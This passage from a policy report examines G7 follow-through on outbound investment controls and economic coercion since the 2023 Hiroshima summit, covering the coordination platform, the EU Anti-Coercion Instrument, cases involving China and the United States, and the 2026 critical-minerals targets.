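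Treasury also used its power under the law to add biotechnology, including work on pharmaceutical compounds, biofuels and brain-computer interfaces. The proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

A ban that covers biofuels and every kind of AI is hard to reconcile with the measure Yellen called "narrowly scoped", or with the "narrow set" of technologies in the G7 statement. Rhodium Group describes the change as "expanding the yard and raising the fence". The ban is also hard to reconcile with the licences for Nvidia's H200 chips. If Treasury adopts the proposal, an American company with a licence could sell a Chinese AI developer the chips to train its models, but an American venture fund could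 not buy a share of that developer.

### What the other members have done

The United States appears to be the only G7 member with binding rules specifically for outbound investment in advanced technology. France, Germany and Italy take part in a European review that gathers information but does not restrict investment.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen mentioned controls on outbound investment in March 2023, before the G7 statement, and the Commission took up the idea in a paper that June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission lays foundations for discussions on strengthening EU's economic security*. In July it set up a group of experts from the member states. The experts confirmed that governments did not systematically collect data on such investments, so nobody could say how large the risk was.

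The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025) asked member states to fill that gap by reviewing investments in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021, and assessing the risks. The Commission did not single out China. For generative AI it set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same as for the American ban, with exceptions for systems that rely heavily on biological data or are designed for biotechnology, space or defence. If a German fund made the Californian fund's investment, the deal would fall outside the recommended review because the chatbot is below the threshold.

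The statement influenced the Commission's wording. The recommendation's preamble says that "Union capital, expertise, and knowledge" should not fuel a "narrow set of technological advances", which is the leaders' phrase from Hiroshima with "Union" in place of "our companies'". This is good evidence that the statement gave officials a shared description of the problem, but much weaker evidence that it affected policy, because von der Leyen had raised the subject two months before the summit.

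Progress since then has been slow, partly because member states are still mainly responsible for investment policy. According to Dechert, they sent interim reports in July 2025 and had until 30 June 2026 to submit full ones, after which the European Commission was to make its own assessment. In December 2025, the Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* listed the recommendation among the EU's tools, alongside its binding laws on inbound investment and dual-use exports. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a binding law on outbound investment by early December 2026.

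The United Kingdom moved quickly to collect evidence on the risks of outbound investment. On 8 June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Biden declared a shared aim of keeping their companies' "capital and expertise" from fuelling military advances in countries of concern. Within two weeks, the UK government published *Addressing the national security risks posed by certain types of outbound investment* (2023), in which it promised talks with businesses and investors to help officials assess the risk but made no rule. Later changes to British investment screening, described in the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, concern domestic sectors such as water and AI. Britain still seems to have no separate regime for outbound investment.

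Japan and Canada appear to have done less. Neither is known to have adopted an outbound programme like the American one or a review like the European one by late 2026. For Japan, this fits the doubts its officials expressed in Niigata.

Pressure on American allies to limit investment in sensitive technology abroad may grow. The COINS Act encourages American agencies to work with allies on programmes like that of the United States. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use its trade deals to press partners to adopt similar limits, because American investors will object to rules that their competitors do not face.

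## Economic coercion and the platform to answer it

The G7 leaders used much stronger language about economic coercion than about outbound investment. They promised that such coercion would "fail and face consequences", and they launched the Coordination Platform to help them keep that promise.

### The cases behind the promise

The leaders did not say whose coercion they meant. The British government had been more explicit about China in a briefing the day before, according to DispatchLIVE's *G7 leaders agree to new initiative to fight economic coercion* (2023). Mirna Galic (2023), of the United States Institute of Peace, connects the wording to China's treatment of Australia and South Korea, and to Russia's use of its energy supplies.

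In 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for an independent investigation into the origins of COVID-19. China retaliated against Australian exports of barley, wine, red meat, timber and lobsters, as Asialink's *The G7's anti-coercion campaign against China could backfire* recounts. South Korea angered China in 2016 by agreeing to host an American missile-defence system. China restricted trade with Lithuania after it let Taiwan open an office in November 2021 under the name Taiwan rather than "Chinese Taipei". Lithuania's economy was less than 1/250th the size of China's, according to figures in RAND's *The Global Movement Against China's Economic Coercion Is Accelerating* (2023). In 2022 Russia cut gas deliveries to European countries that were supporting Ukraine.

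All of these cases fit METI's broad description of coercion, which covers threats as well as trade measures. But many Western sanctions fit it too. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *How the G7 Plans to Counter Economic Coercion by China* distinguishes coercion from sanctions by noting that coercion is usually informal, whereas governments announce sanctions openly. Informal measures are hard to prove, however. METI points out that trade sometimes stops for unclear reasons without any official measure.

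Economic coercion is hard to define because a strict definition would miss much of what China does and a loose one would include much of what the G7 does. The Stimson Center's *Economic Coercion from the People's Republic of China* calls it "a political term" at its core. The leaders avoided the problem by describing the practice without setting criteria for what counts as coercion.

### How the platform would work

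Suppose the platform had existed when China restricted trade with Lithuania. Lithuania is not a G7 member, but the European Union takes part in the G7 and could have raised the case. The process starts with early warning. Lithuanian exporters report that Chinese customs officers have stopped clearing their goods, and EU officials alert the other members. Those members share what they know, such as whether Chinese buyers have told German manufacturers to stop using Lithuanian parts. Together they assess whether this is coercion or an ordinary trade dispute. Then they "explore coordinated responses" and, "where appropriate", counter the coercion. They also coordinate support for Lithuania, again "as appropriate".

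Lithuania got help without a platform. According to RAND, the EU started a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 2022, Taiwan set up a $1 billion credit programme, the United States sent a senior delegation, and Australia increased its cooperation with Lithuania. A platform might have made this help quicker and better organised, but governments that wanted to act could already do so.

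The leaders created no secretariat to receive warnings and set no trigger for a joint assessment, either of which might have pushed a reluctant government to act. Members have no duty to respond even if they agree that a country is the victim of coercion.

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, had hoped for a stronger response and said before the summit that "countermeasures" might be necessary, according to TIME. Other countries preferred coordination and general warnings, Air Freight News reported, because every G7 member depends on China for some important goods. American officials presented the result as a show of unity among allies, according to BusinessMirror's *G-7 moves to counter economic coercion* (2023). It did show unity, but it is unlikely to deter Beijing because it required no sacrifice from members.

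Substantive countermeasures to economic coercion are expensive. RAND lists three options: condemning China jointly, retaliating together with measures such as trade or travel bans, and helping the victim with money or new customers. Joint condemnation is the cheapest. Retaliation hurts companies at home and invites China to respond. G7 members face unequal risks because China buys about a fifth of Japan's exports but only about 7% of exports from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

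A country whose own exporters are not targeted may even gain by staying out of the dispute. When China shuts out Australian wine, French winemakers can sell more in China. This incentive worried Kazuto Suzuki, and the platform does not change it.

### The EU's law

The European Union has a binding law for the same purpose, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to respond to coercion with trade and investment measures. The European Commission proposed the law in December 2021, before the Hiroshima summit, and it entered into force on 27 December 2023.

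Under the law, the Commission first chooses whether to examine a case. The Council, where the member states vote, must then find by a qualified majority that coercion is taking place. The EU tries to settle the matter with the other country and imposes countermeasures only if that fails. The law therefore gives the EU a procedure for reaching a decision, which the platform lacks, though neither requires retaliation.

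*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper by Lukas Schaupp of the Global Trade Policy Observatory, identifies the Council vote as the weak point. Schaupp and his colleagues collected 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven countries, but a qualified majority needs at least 15, so the affected countries could never have carried the vote alone. At least eight governments that were not directly exposed would have had to vote for a finding that might lead to a trade conflict with China or another large economy. The figures do not show that those governments would have refused, since they might have voted for it out of solidarity.

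Schaupp wants the Commission to determine whether coercion has occurred and the member states to keep control over retaliation. He also wants the EU to share the victims' costs. The Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism for members under such pressure and planned to present it in December 2026.

Other governments have also been working on national tools. The US defence act of December 2022 called for a task force on economic coercion. The British government has asked the public whether it needs additional "last-resort tools" against coercion, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *Have your say on the UK's approach to countering economic coercion*. The European and American efforts were under way before the leaders promised at Hiroshima to develop new tools "as needed".

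### Has anyone used the platform?

The platform seems to be active. In October 2023 the G7 trade ministers welcomed the "ongoing work" their officials were contributing to it. On 20 October 2026 the British Foreign Office told a member of Parliament that it engages the G7 on coercion "including through the Economic Coercion Platform" (UK Parliament, *Developing Countries*, 2026).

However, there is no clear public record of a dated meeting, a case the members assessed together, or a response they agreed through the platform. They may well have met in private, since a government under pressure has good reasons not to publicize it, and successful deterrence would also leave little trace. But a threat of consequences works better if the other side can see preparations for them.

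Japan and Germany have been more open about their bilateral consultations on economic security. They agreed to set up the consultations in 2024 and met in Berlin that November and in Tokyo in October 2025, according to Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Japan, Germany, and Europe's Economic Security Agenda*.

WTO dispute settlement has the best documented results. According to METI, China withdrew its measures against Canadian canola and Australian barley and wine after the two countries requested dispute panels. The withdrawals were slow (the barley tariffs lasted more than three years), and it is hard to separate the effect of the panels from that of improving diplomatic relations.

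### China's answer

China's foreign ministry replied to the Hiroshima summit by calling the United States "the real coercer". It cited American sanctions and the disruption of supply chains, and urged the G7 not to become "an accomplice in economic coercion", as Galic reports. Beijing had already complained about American controls on semiconductors.

The G7's implicit defence is that security controls and coercion have different purposes. Security controls are meant to keep a narrow set of technologies out of a rival's military, whereas coercion uses trade to make another government "comply and conform". One test is whether the measure would end if the target changed its policy. Lithuania could probably have ended Chinese pressure by renaming the Taiwanese office. China had no comparable way to end the American chip controls of October 2022, because Washington wanted to deny it the chips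 rather than win a concession.

By this test, China's complaint about the original controls was fairly weak, but the security argument for them has since become weaker. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, and a control that a government will relax for money looks less like a security measure. In *Designing Resilience*, Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, complains more broadly that Trump treats economic security as a bargaining chip, negotiated alongside tariffs.

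The claim that the controls are narrow also had problems from the start. Paul Nadeau, in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *IOG Economic Intelligence Report (Vol. 2 No. 10)*, accepts that the Biden administration sincerely wanted limited controls. But the administration also wanted to stay technologically ahead of China, and he doubts that it could do so while insisting that it was not holding back China's economy.

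### Micron, gallium and rare earths

During the summit weekend, China's internet regulator said that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed a security review and that operators of critical infrastructure could no longer buy them. It did not say what was wrong with the products or which ones it meant. American officials called the ruling economic coercion. Analysts expected limited damage to Micron, because most of its products go into consumer goods such as smartphones.

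The case is awkward for the G7 because its leaders had just reaffirmed that governments should weigh a supplier's political risks when they choose telecommunications equipment, and China could claim to be doing the same. The timing and the lack of published evidence make retaliation for the chip controls a more likely explanation, but neither proves it.

China soon began restricting exports of materials that the G7 countries need. In July 2023, about six weeks after the summit, it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, fibre optics and other electronics. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington expanded its own chip controls. In April 2025, during the tariff war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them.

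The rare-earth licences had by far the greatest effect, because China dominates the industry and manufacturers of cars, electronics and weapons all need rare-earth magnets. Washington and Beijing agreed in October 2025 to pause their trade war. Exports resumed, but many foreign companies were still having trouble getting approval in May 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *G7 decries 'economic coercion' in swipe at China* (2026).

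Crebo-Rediker calls China's controls on heavy rare earths "an acute demonstration of economic coercion". They resemble the American chip controls in form, since both governments cite national security and require a licence. The strongest reason to call the Chinese controls coercive is that Beijing used them to get relief from American pressure. Their success is also a reason to expect more such controls.

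### Japan as a test case

Japan wrote the first draft of the promise and soon had reason to invoke it. In August 2023, China stopped all imports of Japanese seafood when Japan began releasing treated water from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. China said it was protecting consumers, but Japan considered the ban unscientific. That October, the G7 trade ministers called for its repeal. Their call was a joint condemnation, the least demanding of RAND's options. China did not begin to lift the ban until mid-2025.

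A clearer case of coercion followed in November 2025. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan might use force. China demanded that she retract the remark, advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and halted seafood imports again. In January 2026 China also banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and for any other use that would strengthen Japan militarily.

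Beijing was openly punishing Japan for a statement about foreign policy and had said what it wanted. This was clearly the kind of coercion the platform was meant to address. Yet the G7 does not appear to have used it to announce any joint countermeasure or support for Japanese companies, and China faced no visible collective consequences for pressuring the host of the Hiroshima summit. The dispute doesn't prove that the platform is useless, since members may have shared warnings privately.

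### Pressure from inside the G7

The leaders promised to protect G7 members from economic coercion and did not limit the promise to coercion by countries outside the group. Read literally, the promise also covers threats by the United States against other members. The platform is badly suited to such a case because the members would have to share warnings and plan a response with the government making the threat.

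Canada faced this problem days after hosting the G7 at Kananaskis in June 2025, when Trump broke off trade talks because of its tax on digital services and threatened a new tariff. Canada dropped the tax within days. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, unless they agreed to a deal for the United States to acquire Greenland. He withdrew the threat later that month.

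Both cases fit METI's description of coercion, and in the Canadian case the coercion succeeded. The Greenland threat fits especially well because the tariffs had nothing to do with a trade complaint. The EU's law at least applies to any country outside the Union, so the EU could have used it against the United States without its consent.

*G7 France*, a volume of essays for the 2026 summit, treats American trade policy as a problem the other members have to manage together. It advises them to cooperate more closely with each other and with other middle powers while staying on good terms with Trump. That is sensible, but difficult in a group that needs American consent for its texts.

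### From "face consequences" to a 60% ceiling

The wording of the Hiroshima promise lasted about a year. *The Apulia G7 Summit* (Bosticco, 2024) reports that the United States and Italy disagreed before the June 2024 summit about the place of economic security in the discussions. In July, the trade ministers still promised to increase their "collective assessment, preparedness, deterrence, and response", according to *G7 Trade Ministers' Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024).

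The Kananaskis summit ended without a general communiqué, so the leaders had no obvious place to repeat the promise. Their critical minerals action plan was mainly about finding other sources of supply, which would make China less able to threaten supplies.

The G7 (2026) trade ministers addressed economic coercion again in Paris on 6 May 2026. They promised to ensure that attempts or threats to weaponise economic dependencies "will fail", but they no longer said that the coercer would "face consequences". Instead, they said they "stand ready to take actions, where necessary". The leaders used nearly the same language in their declaration on critical minerals at Évian on 17 June, and added that they might act "in a coordinated manner".

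This is a modest retreat from 2023, when the leaders promised consequences. In 2026 they only said they were ready to act. The new texts go further in one respect, since they cover threats as well as attempts. The Évian leaders also condemned "retaliatory measures on critical minerals and their related dual-use items", which probably refers at least partly to China's treatment of Japan. Neither new text mentions the 2023 platform.

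The G7 leaders were much more specific at Évian about reducing dependence. For rare earths and permanent magnets, they aim to cut their dependence on any single supplier outside the G7 and its partner countries to below 60% by 2030, and to reach 50% as soon as possible. They told ministers to set a target for other critical minerals before the end of 2026. They also counted 195 projects announced since the start of the year, totaling €64 billion in investment.

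Unlike the Hiroshima statement, the ceiling gives outsiders a number and a date to check. It is still an aim rather than an obligation, and would leave China with a lot of power. If the G7 and its partners needed 100 tonnes of magnets in 2030 and bought 59 from China, they would meet the target. A Chinese embargo would leave them short of more than half their supply, unless they had stockpiles or other producers could quickly expand.

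The leaders also set up the G7 platform for Critical Minerals Cooperation. Its tasks include sharing information about stockpiles and running emergency exercises, and the leaders asked the International Energy Agency and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, for data that would give early warning of trouble. The leaders had given the coercion platform these same jobs, among others, in 2023. The new platform has outside experts to help, but it covers only minerals, so it would not deal with a ban on seafood or a tariff threat over Greenland.

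### Proposals to repair the platform

Crebo-Rediker would keep the coercion platform and base it in the OECD, whose permanent staff could develop common rules, study threats and support coordinated responses even as governments change. Some developing countries that face the same pressures are already members or candidates. She also wants every participating country to have its own economic security strategy, so that governments can compare threats and plan countermeasures before a crisis.

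She would welcome American participation but insists that the platform must be able to continue without it. She cites a loss of trust, writing that the Trump administration treats allies as economic adversaries and has undermined Europe directly in its pursuit of Greenland. Moving to the OECD would not fully solve this, because the United States is also a member and the organisation normally decides by consensus, so the willing governments would have to form a smaller group within it. The OECD could supply the missing secretariat, but the governments themselves would have to accept a duty to act.

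Before the Évian summit, think-tank researchers Barkin, Bassi and colleagues (2026) made a more cautious proposal in *Boosting Economic Security Collaboration Among G7 Economies and like-Minded Allies*. They recommended that the G7 build on the platform with a contact group for deterring and responding to coercion "from non-G7 actors". Excluding coercion by G7 members makes the idea easier for Washington to accept, but it leaves Canada and the Europeans without help against American threats. The researchers would also bring Australia and South Korea into the G7's early-warning arrangements, which makes sense because both have so much experience of Chinese pressure.

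*Safeguarding the UK against economic coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the British think tank Chatham House, starts from the increasing use of economic statecraft by both the United States and China. It looks for lessons for Britain in the strategies of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and South Korea. The paper discusses American pressure alongside China's, whereas at Hiroshima three and a half years earlier Britain had counted on the United States as a partner against coercion.
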